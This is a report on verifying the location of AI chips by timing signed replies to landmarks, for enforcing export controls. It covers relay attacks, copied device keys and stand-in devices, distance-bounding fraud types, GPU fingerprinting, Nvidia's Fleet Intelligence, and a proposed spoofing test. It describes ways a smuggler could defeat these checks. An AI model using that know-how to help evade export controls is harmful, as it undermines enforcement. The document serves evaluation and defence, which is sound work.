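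The estimated hidden relay distance also depends heavily on the slot length the carrier chooses. It is 260 km with the 0.25 ms slots used in the main results, 499 km with 0.5 ms slots, and 973 km with 1 ms slots. Neither the chip's designer nor the verifier can make up for this with a better chip or a faster landmark.

Moving the landmark 1,000 km from the 5G core raised the acceptance limit to 15.95 ms but left the tolerance almost unchanged, at 2.62 ms. The distance bound at vacuum speed nearly tripled, from about 860 to 2,390 km. This bound is much larger than the hidden relay distance because the latter assumes that relayed traffic must also cross the long cable. An owner who could replace that cable with a faster link would have more time for the relay. The time saved would be greater with a real cable that takes detours, since the simulated one was nearly as direct as glass fibre can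 be.

Rajaraman and colleagues set the acceptance limits and counted false rejections on the same rounds, which guaranteed a rate near 0.1%. A fair test would count rejections on separate rounds, preferably from a different time and site. The researchers call the hidden relay distance an estimate, not a security guarantee, partly because a longer run could contain a faster honest reply than any seen so far. They also leave open how a verifier could measure honest replies at a real site without interference from the owner, who could slow them down as in the 3 ms example above.

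## How can the verifier know that the right chip answered?

A relay takes time because each challenge still has to reach the real chip. A stand-in device near the landmark avoids this delay if it holds a copy of the device key, because it can sign the challenge itself. Its reply is as fast as an honest one, so it meets every distance bound.

The distance bound is still true, because a device holding the key is near the landmark. The verifier wrongly assumes that only one device holds the key. Extra landmarks and stricter time limits don't help, because the stand-in device is where it appears to be.

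### Copied keys

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that delay-based location checks can succeed only if owners cannot read their chips' private keys. An owner who can read a key could copy it to another chip that runs the same protocol and leave that chip at the approved site. People with physical access have extracted keys from commercial secure hardware.

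A copied key is hard to notice. The verifier might suspect a copy if the same key answered from two places, but the displaced chip never has to answer. The stand-in may not need to be an AI chip, since a small computer could sign the challenge and, if the same key also signs the chip's attestation, produce the attestation too. An inspector who opened the server would see the difference, but a landmark would not detect it.

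The damage from extracting one key depends on how the vendor creates and stores the chips' keys. If each chip generates its own key, the owner of a thousand chips has to extract a thousand keys to hide them all. If the vendor derives the keys from a common secret, or keeps copies, a single theft could expose the key of every chip it has sold. An evaluator should therefore estimate the cost of extraction per chip and compare it with the chip's price.

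A key can also remain usable after its chip is retired. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight points out that someone could recover identifiers from a retired data-centre processor and use them to give another processor "an entirely different life". The verifier should stop accepting a key once the owner reports the chip as scrapped.

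### Distance-bounding protocols

The first distance-bounding protocol, from Brands and Chaum's *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1994), has three phases, of which the verifier times only one. For an AI chip it would work like this:

1. The chip picks a secret string of random bits and sends the landmark a commitment, which is a sealed version that it can open later but can't change.
2. The landmark sends a single random bit and starts its clock. The chip combines this bit with the next bit of its secret string (the result is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ) and returns the result at once. They repeat this n times.
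3. The chip opens the commitment and signs a record of all the challenges and replies. The landmark checks the signature, the replies and the times.

An attacker who has to reply before the right answer can arrive must guess, and each guess has a one-half chance of being right. The chance of passing n rounds is therefore (1/2)ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

The slow signature comes after the timed phase because its duration varies. *Security of Distance-Bounding* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues) gives the example of a device that takes 100 ms to sign, with a variation of 0.1%. That 0.1 ms adds 15 km of uncertainty to a distance bound at the speed of light in a vacuum, which is far too much for a door lock but would hardly matter for most AI chips. A 10% variation would matter, since it would add 1,500 km.

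Avoine and colleagues define five kinds of fraud against such protocols. The table applies them to AI chips.

| Fraud | What happens | Equivalent for an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | An attacker acting alone passes as the genuine device | A stand-in answers without any help from the chip |
| Distance fraud | A dishonest device seems closer than it is, with no helper nearby | A displaced chip with altered software replies before the challenge arrives |
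| Mafia fraud | An attacker passes messages between the verifier and an honest device far away | A relay forwards the challenges to a displaced chip |
| Terrorist fraud | A dishonest device far away helps an accomplice near the verifier, without giving it an advantage in later attempts | Equipment at the approved site answers the timed bits, and the displaced chip signs the record |
| Distance hijacking | A dishonest device far away exploits an honest one near the verifier | A displaced chip takes credit for timed replies from someone else's chip |

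Terrorist fraud is the main danger in moving the signature out of the timed phase. If the host computer handles the quick replies because it is faster, it also knows the secret string. The owner can then leave the host at the approved site and take the chip abroad, where it can still sign because the signature is not timed. The protocol protects against this only if the secret string never leaves the chip.

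Later protocols try to discourage terrorist fraud by making the distant device reveal its long-term key whenever it helps an accomplice. They assume its owner does not want to give the key away. These protocols do not try to prevent a device from simply handing over its key, which Avoine and colleagues call the "trivial vulnerability".

Protocols designed for cards and car keys assume that the holder won't share the secret key. This makes sense for a bank card, whose holder would lose money if someone else had the key. But a smuggler loses nothing by copying a chip's key into another device, which can then keep answering from the approved location after the chip has been moved. These protocols therefore offer less protection here than their proofs suggest, and the hardware has to keep the key from the chip's own owner.

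### The limits of proving a position

Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that a protocol cannot do without a secret key, even if several landmarks act together. If colluding devices can do everything an honest device can, they can convince the landmarks that a device is somewhere none of them is.

Suppose two landmarks are checking a site between them. One colluding device, A, is 150 km west of the site, and another, B, is 150 km east. A signal at vacuum speed takes 0.5 ms to travel from either device to the site.

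The western landmark's challenge reaches device A 0.5 ms before it would have reached the site. A forwards it to device B, 300 km away, which takes 1 ms, and waits 1 ms before using its own copy. Both devices therefore start using the challenge 0.5 ms after an honest device at the site would have received it. They handle the eastern landmark's challenge the same way, with the roles reversed, and both compute the honest reply 0.5 ms late. But A's reply to the western landmark takes 0.5 ms less to arrive than a reply from the site would, as does B's reply to the eastern landmark, so both replies arrive exactly on time.

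The general proof puts one device on the line between each landmark and the site, all at the same distance from the site. Any two devices are at most twice that distance apart, so they have time to share the challenges. So n colluding devices are enough to defeat a protocol with n landmarks. Stronger cryptography doesn't prevent this, because the devices run the honest program, only slightly late and slightly closer to the landmarks.

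The theorem assumes that the colluding devices can communicate secretly at the speed of light and can be anywhere except at the site itself. It also assumes that the honest device has no secret that the attackers lack. The attackers may have clones of it, so only its position can identify it.

This last assumption fails if the chip has a key that can't be copied. A and B can still intercept the challenges, but they can't compute the reply, so they have to send the challenge to the real chip and wait for its signature. The attack is then a relay again, and the distance bound holds for the chip. Chandran and colleagues mention that the verifier could give every device tamper-proof, unclonable hardware containing a secret, but they set this solution aside because they wanted to know what position alone could prove. In their own solution, the landmarks broadcast more random data than the attackers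 can store.

Smugglers have an easier task than the attackers in the theorem, because they have a building at the approved site and can put a stand-in there.

Quantum position verification avoids the theorem by including quantum particles in the exchange, which attackers can't copy. However, Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues proved in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* that attackers who share enough entangled particles can still cheat. In the latest experiment, Kon, Bigagli and colleagues (2026) located a device to within about 60 m of two verifiers, using less than 22 minutes of data and assuming an attacker with restricted abilities (*Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks*). Even a perfect version would prove only that some device was at the site, so a stand-in there would pass without having to cheat.

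### Where to sign the reply

A challenge from a landmark arrives at the data centre's router, which passes it to the server's network card. Software on the host processor reads the challenge and passes it to the AI chip over the server's internal connection. The reply returns by the same path. Any of these components could sign the reply, and the measured delay applies to whichever one does, which may not be the AI chip.

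If the router signs the reply, a fast reply shows that the router is near the landmark. The AI chip could be in another country, or have no connection to that router. A reply signed by the network card or the host has the same limitation. These components also can't reliably confirm which chips are behind them. In discussing how to verify a cluster's layout, O'Gara and colleagues note that network cards and switches receive information only about devices connected to them directly. The host has information about its own server's connections but may have none about the layout of the rest of the cluster.

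The timing applies to the AI chip only if the chip itself signs the challenge internally after receiving it. The host that carries the messages doesn't have to be trusted, because it can delay or redirect them but can't produce the signature.

A location check can fail to locate the chip even when every signature is genuine. Suppose a server in Malaysia answers a ping within 1 ms, and the verifier then asks for the chip's attestation, which arrives 60 ms later. The ping shows that the server is nearby, and the attestation shows that the chip exists and runs approved software. The chip could still be in Shanghai, because neither response shows that it is in the server.

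Delegation can cause the same problem. To save time, a designer might have the chip certify a temporary key once and let the host use that key for all the timed replies. The host could then keep answering after the chip was moved elsewhere. An evaluator should test for this by disconnecting the chip and repeating the check. If the verifier still accepts the replies, the check is measuring the host's delay rather than the chip's.

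If the private key is in a separate security component on the circuit board, the check times that component's replies, and an owner might be able to separate it from the processor that does the AI work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing both in one tamper-proof enclosure. A "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and authenticate outgoing data. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the private key.

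With the enclosure, a failed extraction also leaves the owner with a chip that can't answer any challenge, and the verifier can treat the lack of a response as a warning. But the enclosure is a proposal, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus described another arrangement to Semiconductor Engineering, in which a security processor with its own networking software would measure the response times of trusted servers when the chip starts up. The servers would have to prove their identity. Otherwise, Best warned, the owner of a private data centre could imitate them and the chip would accept a false result. The verifier would also have to trust the chip's clock, which isn't necessary when a landmark measures the time.

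### Fingerprinting the chip

All these arrangements depend on a secret that someone might copy. A verifier could instead identify a chip by tiny physical differences that arise in manufacturing and that nobody can deliberately reproduce. A physically unclonable function is a circuit that turns these differences into an answer. Avoine and colleagues mention a 2011 distance-bounding protocol that used one.

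In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to get a similar effect from existing AI chips using only software. A GPU, the most common type of AI chip, contains many blocks of processing cores that work in parallel. Their program makes these blocks race, over many rounds, to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which the blocks reach the counter differs slightly from chip to chip, and the record of these orders is the chip's fingerprint.

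The program also takes a number, called a seed, which determines which core in each block takes part and how long it waits. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, so a fingerprint recorded for an old seed won't match a new one. Before selling a chip, the vendor would record its fingerprints for many seeds. The verifier would later send one of those seeds as the challenge and compare the resulting fingerprint with the recorded one.

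Tee and Happel tested 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, for 480 runs in all. They used eight runs per chip and seed as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 98.5%. In another test with 8 chips and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

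This result is promising for unmodified chips, but the test was easier than a real check. The program picked the closest of 24 recorded chips, so it always named one of them, even if the match was poor. A verifier has to decide whether a fingerprint is close enough to that of one particular chip, and reject it if it isn't. Fingerprints from the same chip occasionally varied a lot, so a strict limit would reject some honest chips, while a loose one might accept the wrong chips. Tee and Happel plotted the differences but didn't calculate false rejection and false acceptance rates.

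They also say they have not yet tested whether a fingerprint survives years of use, transport, a restart or a change in temperature, or whether it remains distinctive among many more chips.

### Is the fingerprint fast enough to time?

One run takes about 2.9 seconds. If the verifier subtracted none of this time from the measured delay, the distance bound would be about 435,000 km, which is farther than the Moon.

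The verifier therefore has to subtract the shortest time in which the owner could complete a run, and must know this time precisely. An error of 1% is 29 ms, or 4,350 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. To keep the error below 300 km, the verifier would have to know this time to within 2 ms, or 0.07%. Tee and Happel do not report how much the running time varies. They acknowledge that an owner might hide a chip's move in this variation, or gain time by optimising the program or running the chip faster.

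A fingerprint taken outside the timed exchange would show only that the real chip still worked somewhere. A displaced chip could compute a genuine fingerprint and send it over any connection, while a stand-in with a copied key answered the timed challenge.

Even a fast fingerprint wouldn't stop a relay, because a relay returns the real chip's own answer. The fingerprint would replace the device key as proof of identity, but the verifier would still need precise timing to notice the extra distance.

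### Can someone imitate the fingerprint?

A chip's owner can run the fingerprinting program as often as they like, so they might learn to predict its answers. Tee and Happel state that the method is secure only if nobody can simulate the chip well enough and fast enough to answer a new seed without it. They haven't tested this, and expect that doing so would take several rounds of attempted attacks. As a precaution, they suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, including some that the owner wouldn't see in advance.

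An owner could also try to compute all the answers before moving the chip. With a 32-bit seed, one chip would need almost 400 years to run all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities. But the verifier can use only seeds that the vendor has recorded. One check a day for a year requires 365 seeds, and an owner who knew which ones they were could run them in 18 minutes.

The verifier must therefore keep the list of seeds secret. It must also keep the recorded fingerprints secret, because anyone who had them could build a stand-in that looked up the answers. The method removes the secret key from the chip, where the owner can attack it, but creates a central database whose theft would expose every chip in it. At eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, recording enough fingerprints for a year of daily checks would take almost two and a half hours per chip before sale.

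### Topology certificates

Alpay and Alpay, whose network measurements were described earlier, also identify chips by measuring how many clock cycles each block of cores needs to read from different parts of the chip's memory. They put the resulting map of delays in a "topology certificate", along with the network measurements and a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.

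The map barely changed when Alpay and Alpay ran an Nvidia RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took 358 snapshots. The delay for a typical block varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average reading time. They then compared this chip with an RTX PRO 6000. With differences in overall speed removed, a program assigned the measurements from every block to the correct chip.

That 100% result is little evidence that the maps would expose a substitute chip, because the two chips are different products. One has 170 blocks of cores and the other has 188, so counting the blocks would have been enough to tell them apart. A smuggler might replace a chip with another of the same model. Alpay and Alpay did not test whether their maps can distinguish two such chips, and cite earlier research for that claim. Their test also lasted six hours at a steady load, so it does not show how the map changes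 over years of use.

The maps are better at recognising the type of chip. An older V100 showed no division in its memory system, while an H200 and a B200 each showed two halves. In the B200, reading across the boundary took 30 extra cycles. Such differences could expose a cheap device left in place of an expensive one, unless the cheap device could return a recording.

Replayed recordings are a greater danger with latency maps than with Tee and Happel's method, in which a seed changes the fingerprint at every check. A latency map is useful because it stays the same, so someone who has measured it once could replay it with a little random variation. To prevent this, the verifier would have to add an unpredictable challenge that changes what the chip measures.

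Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents relays from fooling the check, because a different chip doesn't reproduce the registered map. They didn't test this, and they overlook a relay to the registered chip itself. A snapshot of the whole chip takes about 2.5 seconds, and they timed the host's network replies separately. A nearby host could therefore answer the network test while the registered chip produced its map in another country. From the hash, the verifier could tell that nobody had changed the two results after they were combined, but not whether they came from the same place.

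A much shorter measurement could fit inside the timed reply. If Tee and Happel's program ran a thousand times faster, it would take 2.9 ms and add 435 km to the distance bound if the verifier subtracted none of that time. That would be acceptable in Kuala Lumpur but not in Gdansk. Neither team tested how reliably such a short measurement could identify a chip.

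## What has been built and tested on real chips so far?

Engineers have built delay-based location checks for at least two generations of Nvidia chips. One is a prototype for the H100, and the other is Nvidia's own software for its newer chips. Both use keys already in the chips. The accounts of these checks include no error rates and mention no attempts to fool them, so they give little evidence of how well either would work against a smuggler.

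### The H100 prototype

Avellar and Grunewald write that a "rudimentary version" of the method worked on H100 chips. Transformer adds that the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. Neither source names the builder or gives the number of landmarks, their locations or the round-trip times.

The method uses the chip's attestation feature. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in the processors. The builders therefore needed no new chip and could rent their landmarks. This makes it more plausible that manufacturers could introduce the check quickly. IAPS thought doing so might take as little as six months.

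The most useful missing result is how long an H100 takes to sign a challenge. One bench measurement would show whether the chip could pass a location check near a restricted border, as in Gdansk, or only at distant sites such as Melbourne.

The verifier knows a rented landmark's position only roughly, because a Cloud Run customer chooses a region, not a particular machine or building. It has to add that uncertainty to the distance bound. An extra 50 km would make the result useless in Gdansk, though it makes no difference in Melbourne.

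### How Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works

Reuters described Nvidia's version in December 2025, in a story The Standard published as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Unnamed sources said Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately and would offer it as an optional software update. It would use the GPU's confidential computing functions, which protect data during processing and include attestation. According to *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, The Decoder's summary of the Reuters report, the software measures the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

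Nvidia itself presented the software as a tool for managing data centres. It has since released it free of charge under the name Fleet Intelligence. As Nvidia describes the service, it works like this:

1. The operator installs a program, called the agent, on each server and registers it with Nvidia.
2. The agent collects data such as temperature, power use and hardware errors, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. It can't change the server's configuration.
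3. The agent also asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them using certificates stored on the device, which Nvidia can trace back to its own root certificate.
4. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with the values it expects for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail.
5. The operator sees the result on a dashboard.

Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects. The owner of a diverted chip can also alter that code and run the altered version, so the agent's own reports are only as trustworthy as the owner. However, an altered agent still can't forge the GPU's signature.

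The signature is available only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation, but can't attest them. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* lists the same restriction. If the prototype's builders did use attestation on an H100, the restriction comes from Nvidia's software, not the chip. This matters because smugglers trade Hopper chips, among others. Transformer cites a New York Times report that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold H100s.

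### Where does the location come from?

Nvidia's technical documents, which predate the November requirement, do not explain how Fleet Intelligence finds a chip's location. *Architecture* describes the data's path from the GPU to the cloud service but does not mention landmarks or a timed exchange. *Configuration* lists no settings for location or delay.

The closest thing to a location in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the "compute zone", a group of machines in the same data centre, state or country. According to the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, new machines appear as "Unassigned" until the operator puts them in a zone. Operators can also enter a zone when they register the agent. Because the operator chooses the zone, a machine in Shanghai could be listed under Malaysia.

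EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) that the location check uses server data and communication delay. Nvidia could measure that delay in two ways, only one of which would locate the chip.

Nvidia's servers could time the agent's ordinary connections, which would require no visible setting on the customer's side. But the main processor in the customer's server answers those connections, so the delay would show at most where that server is. If the operator routes the agent's traffic through an intermediate computer, as data centres with strict firewalls often do, Nvidia might be timing that computer instead.

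The other possibility is to time a reply that the GPU signs. Registering the agent stores the address of a service that issues nonces (single-use numbers), so the software already seems to have a source of fresh challenges. However, Nvidia does not say how long a GPU takes to produce its signed measurements. If producing them took 100 ms and the verifier could subtract none of that time, the distance bound would be at least 15,000 km. A usable check would need a much shorter signed reply, with the full attestation sent afterwards under the same key.

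The positions of Nvidia's landmarks also matter. Suppose a chip is in Kuala Lumpur and the nearest landmark is in Tokyo, about 5,300 km away. Even over a perfectly straight glass cable, the round trip takes 53 ms. A signal at vacuum light speed could travel about 8,000 km each way in that time, so the check only shows that the chip is within 8,000 km of Tokyo, a circle that contains all of China. A landmark in Singapore is only 300 km from the chip and almost 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so any reply within about 13 ms would rule out Hainan and the mainland, which is farther away.

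According to The Decoder, the system is about as accurate as other internet-based services. This suggests that the system produces a location estimate, which an owner could distort by delaying some replies more than others.

### Who can switch it off?

The operator can turn attestation off with one setting. Nvidia's *Usage* also explains how to stop the agent or remove its registration, after which the agent sends Nvidia nothing. Nvidia lists retiring a machine as one reason to do this. If a GPU disappears from the dashboard, its owner may have scrapped it, sold it or sent it to China.

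Operators can also run the agent offline and save its data to files. That is useful for monitoring a cluster with no internet connection, but a delay-based check can't work without one.

Letting customers inspect and remove the monitoring program makes commercial sense, because foreign customers are then more likely to accept it. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, and that Nvidia replied that they contained no kill switches or backdoors. But because customers can remove the program, export control requires someone to keep a record of the chips that should be reporting and follow up when they don't.

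Operators also control how often attestation runs. The default is once every 24 hours, and the minimum interval is five minutes. If location checks followed the same schedule, Nvidia would need about 31 hours at the shortest interval, or more than a year at the default, to complete the 374 rounds that 5G CATS typically needed to expose a 100 km relay. Real networks would give different numbers, but a daily check is clearly too infrequent for this kind of test.

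### The November 2026 requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programmes. The announcement came shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress (ABC News, *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance*, 2026). Huang had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

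According to IANS, Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for BIS audits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia had earlier taken a smaller step in that region, where cloud providers had to join its monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

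Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia's release doesn't give a start date or list the covered chip models. Nvidia also hasn't said what will happen to a provider that refuses. The choice of models is especially important because if the requirement covers Hopper chips, Nvidia will have to add attestation for them or accept reports that the chip hasn't signed.

According to the release, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia may have checked the location of fewer, because the service also monitors chips that it can't attest. The total covered is also less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025, according to the estimate Tavenner gives. The chips already in the service are probably not representative of the chips at risk, because their owners joined while it was optional.

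Nvidia could still use a fleet of this size to measure how much honest reply times vary across many data centres, networks and chip models. If it published those distributions, outsiders could calculate the timing tolerance and the false rejection rate.

The requirement doesn't cover some of the most common smuggling routes. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves re-export by a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia. Such a company may never install the chips or run a cloud service. The new rule should make it harder for a working neocloud to sell or move its GPUs unnoticed, but it won't reveal who rents them. A provider could lease chips in Malaysia to a customer in China and pass every location check, so access to rented chips needs separate rules. Nvidia said it would apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide.

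Nvidia would also be checking its own customers. Because of this conflict of interest, CSET wanted a certified third party to run the landmarks, whereas Avellar and Grunewald assign the job to chip manufacturers. A manufacturer knows its chips and holds the certificates, so it can probably start sooner. But it sets the time limit, and it loses sales if a check exposes a large customer. BIS audits would be a better safeguard if auditors could see the raw round-trip times as well as the final result.

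### AMD and Intel

Avellar and Grunewald write that AMD, which also designs AI chips in the United States, could introduce delay-based checks through a firmware update. Each chip would need a unique secret key, secure storage for it, a limited interface for answering challenges, and software to communicate with the landmarks.

For storage, they suggest a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that holds keys, or a similar solution. In many servers, the TPM is a separate part on the main circuit board, so a manufacturer could provide everything on the list and still have a check that locates the board rather than the AI chip.

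Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can cover a machine with both an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. Intel checks the processor's signed statement itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. It then combines the two results in one signed token. If Nvidia's service is slow or unavailable, Intel may be unable to issue the token.

An independent verifier could use such a token to confirm what hardware and software a machine has. It should not use the token's arrival time to estimate the chip's distance, because the delay would also include processing time on two companies' servers. Full independence from the manufacturer is hard to achieve, because even if a third party owns the landmarks and measures the delays, Intel still relies on Nvidia to judge whether a GPU's evidence is genuine.

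### The public evidence

The table compares the two systems built for location checks with the academic experiments described earlier. Of these, only 5G CATS included relays, and only in simulation.

The accuracy and spoofing cells are empty for the H100 prototype because neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald give any results, and for Fleet Intelligence because Nvidia's technical documents contain no location measurements. Tee and Happel's landmark and location-accuracy cells are empty because their experiment had no landmarks.

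| System | What signs the reply | Who runs the landmarks | Published accuracy | Published spoofing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 prototype | Probably the GPU, through attestation | Operator not named; servers on Google Cloud Run | Empty | Empty |
| Nvidia Fleet Intelligence | The GPU for attestation, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin only; not stated for location | Nvidia, according to press reports | Empty | Empty |
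| Alpay and Alpay, rented B200 and V100 | Nothing; ordinary network replies | Operators of public servers | Best-fit position within 44 km (B200) and 270 km (V100) of the provider's stated site | False location claims only; all 11 excluded for the B200 |
| Tee and Happel, 24 rented H200s | Nothing; the GPU produces a fingerprint | Empty | Empty for location; 98.8% of single runs matched the right chip | No attempt to imitate a fingerprint |
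| 5G CATS, simulation only | Circuits in the same package as the AI chip | Simulated server beside the carrier's 5G core | Estimated hidden relay distance of 260 km in glass fibre | Simulated relays; every round failed from 300 km |

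## What would a sound spoofing test consist of?

In a spoofing test, people with realistic means try to make the verifier accept a chip that isn't where its owner says it is. No developer of the systems described so far has published a relay test on real AI chips. The following procedure is therefore a proposal, and nobody has run it as a whole. It draws on published experiments and on standards that testers in other fields already use.

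### The claim, the forbidden area and the attacker

The evaluator has to write down the claim before measuring anything. For export control, it might be "this chip is not in China". The evaluator then needs an exact map of the forbidden area. For a chip in Hsinchu, the longest permissible round-trip time depends on whether the map includes the islands off Fujian or only the mainland.

The claim should also specify how many challenges the verifier sends, how it treats a missing reply and how often an owner may try again after a refusal. Suppose a displaced chip has a 1% chance of passing a single check. If its owner gets 100 independent attempts and needs only one success, the chance of passing is 63%. At 0.1% per check, it is almost 10%. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), the international standard for testing fingerprint readers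 and similar devices against fakes, allows an attack to consist of one attempt or several. If a location check permits retries, one trial should include all of them.

IAPS sorts chip owners into three classes, using terms from an earlier report by Aarne, Fist and Withers. The last column of the table, which is not from IAPS, lists suggested resources for a test team playing each class.

| Class | Behaviour | Examples from IAPS | Proposed resources for the test team |
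|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and is very averse to discovery | US technology companies | Ordinary internet connections and software that delays replies |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends substantial sums but still wants to avoid discovery | International shell companies | Private fibre, full control of the host and local network, months of preparation |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very large sums and doesn't mind discovery | Rogue states and their intelligence agencies | All of the above, plus links at nearly vacuum speed, a copied device key and control of one landmark |

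IAPS associates the covertly adversarial class with export-control enforcement against large international companies, so a certificate for export control should cover at least that class. The equipment in the last column will need regular revision, because a shell company that can't extract a device key itself might be able to buy one from someone who has.

### Six steps

| Step | What the evaluator varies | What the evaluator measures | What a pass would show |
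|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed sites | Quality of the connection, distance to the border | True positions of chips and landmarks | Later errors come from the system, not from the map |
| Honest baseline | Time, workload and site | Share of honest checks refused or unanswered | Honest owners can live with the system |
| Relays | Added delay | Share of checks accepted at each length | The verifier catches relays from a stated length upwards |
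| Selective delay | Delay towards each landmark | Share of displaced chips accepted | Slowing the replies cannot clear a displaced chip |
| Stand-in | What the substitute device holds | Whether the verifier accepts it | The check depends on the chip itself |
| False landmark | Which landmark reports falsely, and by how much | Displaced chips accepted, honest chips refused | One break-in is not enough to clear a chip |

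### Surveyed sites

Evaluators need to know where the chip really is to count errors. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Real time locating systems* (2016), a standard for testing positioning systems that are mostly used indoors, allows them to use either points surveyed in advance or a second positioning system as a reference. Surveyed points are simpler for AI chips. The evaluator installs the server or watches someone install it, records the coordinates and seals the cabinet. An error of one kilometre in the recorded coordinates is harmless at most sites. The landmarks need to be surveyed too, because in the experiment with 169 public servers, at least one was not where its operator had registered it.

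The ISO/IEC positioning standard warns that testers should not expect to do such tests in a laboratory, because the surroundings affect the result. It lists five types of building, from a wooden house to an underground structure. Walls make no difference to a reply that travels by cable, so an evaluator of chip checks should vary the network connection instead. One site might be next to a large internet exchange and another dependent on a single provider. A third should be close to a restricted border. At least one should have a bad connection, because a smuggler can choose which site to declare.

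The evaluator can't take a controlled chip to China without a licence, but can draw a mock border between two permitted places, such as Kuala Lumpur and Singapore, which are about 300 km apart. The test team declares that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur but puts it in Singapore, which the test treats as forbidden territory. The calculation is the same as at a real border, but the network routes differ. IAPS notes in a later proposal that China's internet filtering and network structure may lengthen delays. A mock border between two well-connected cities is therefore probably harder for the verifier than a real border with China, as long as a smuggler in China would have to use the public internet.

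### An honest baseline

The evaluator next checks honest chips for several weeks. One check every 15 minutes gives 2,880 in a 30-day month at each site. The chip should be idle for part of that time and fully loaded for the rest, and the host should also be busy at times. The challenges should go out at random times. Rajaraman and colleagues randomized the timing in their 5G simulation so that challenges would not keep reaching the network at the same point in its schedule.

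A sound test should count missing replies separately. The ISO/IEC biometrics standard defines one non-response rate for honest users and another for fakes. Without such a count, a verifier that never reached a tenth of honest chips could report a false rejection rate of zero.

The order of the failures matters as much as their number, so the evaluator should publish the sequence of results, with times, and not only the total. Ten rejections in a row could get an honest chip flagged by a system that counts misses, as 5G CATS does, while ten spread over a month would only be a nuisance.

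### Relays of stepped length

For the relay step, the test team lengthens the path between the landmark and the chip and records the share of checks that the verifier accepts. A reasonable series is 0, 25, 50, 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 km of glass fibre. At 0 km the relay equipment is in place without any extra cable, which isolates the delay that the equipment adds. The team should run the series once with the relay starting at the declared site and once with it starting beside the landmark, which leaves more of the allowed delay for the relay.

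The series should continue past the first relay length at which the verifier rejects every attempt, because the acceptance rate may not fall smoothly as the relay gets longer. Systems that hold replies for a fixed time slot can absorb the added delay, as default 5G did with relays of up to about 1,000 km.

Most steps will use a delay emulator instead of a new cable. An emulator is a device or program that holds every message for a set time before passing it on. It might release messages in small batches or hold some slightly longer than others, and the verifier could then detect these irregularities rather than the distance.

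The remedy is to repeat a few steps with real fibre. A 50 km reel of ordinary glass fibre delays a signal by about 0.245 ms on each pass, so it adds about 0.49 ms to the round trip of a challenge and its reply. With the emulator set to the same delay, the round-trip times should have the same distribution as with the reel, and the verifier should accept about the same share of checks. If the shares differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should rely on the results from the reel.

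A real relay also has equipment along the way. In the 5G simulation, each additional router raised the acceptance limit by 65 microseconds, about as much as 6.5 km of relay cable. An emulated relay without routers is therefore slightly better than most smugglers could build, so the test errs in the attacker's favor, as a security test should. Similarly, under the ISO/IEC biometrics standard, testers who have no model of the attacker's skill may assume that the attacker always achieves the best possible quality.

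Emulation can also miss evidence that a real relay would leave. Rajaraman and colleagues added their delay on the chip's side of the radio link, so the device appeared normal to the base station. They point out that relaying the radio signal itself would change the base station's distance measurement. At least one trial at each site should therefore use a chip that has physically been moved, as in the Singapore example.

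Testers should report the results in milliseconds of added delay as well as kilometres. Someone who later worries about a faster type of cable can then convert the old results without repeating the test.

### Selective delay, stand-ins and a false landmark

The evaluator can simulate much of the selective-delay step by taking a displaced chip's recorded round-trip times, adding a different delay for each landmark and rerunning the verifier's decision program. The 2010 experiment on forged locations tried 50 false positions for each target, which would be sensible here too. The test team then repeats the most successful combinations of delays on the live system.

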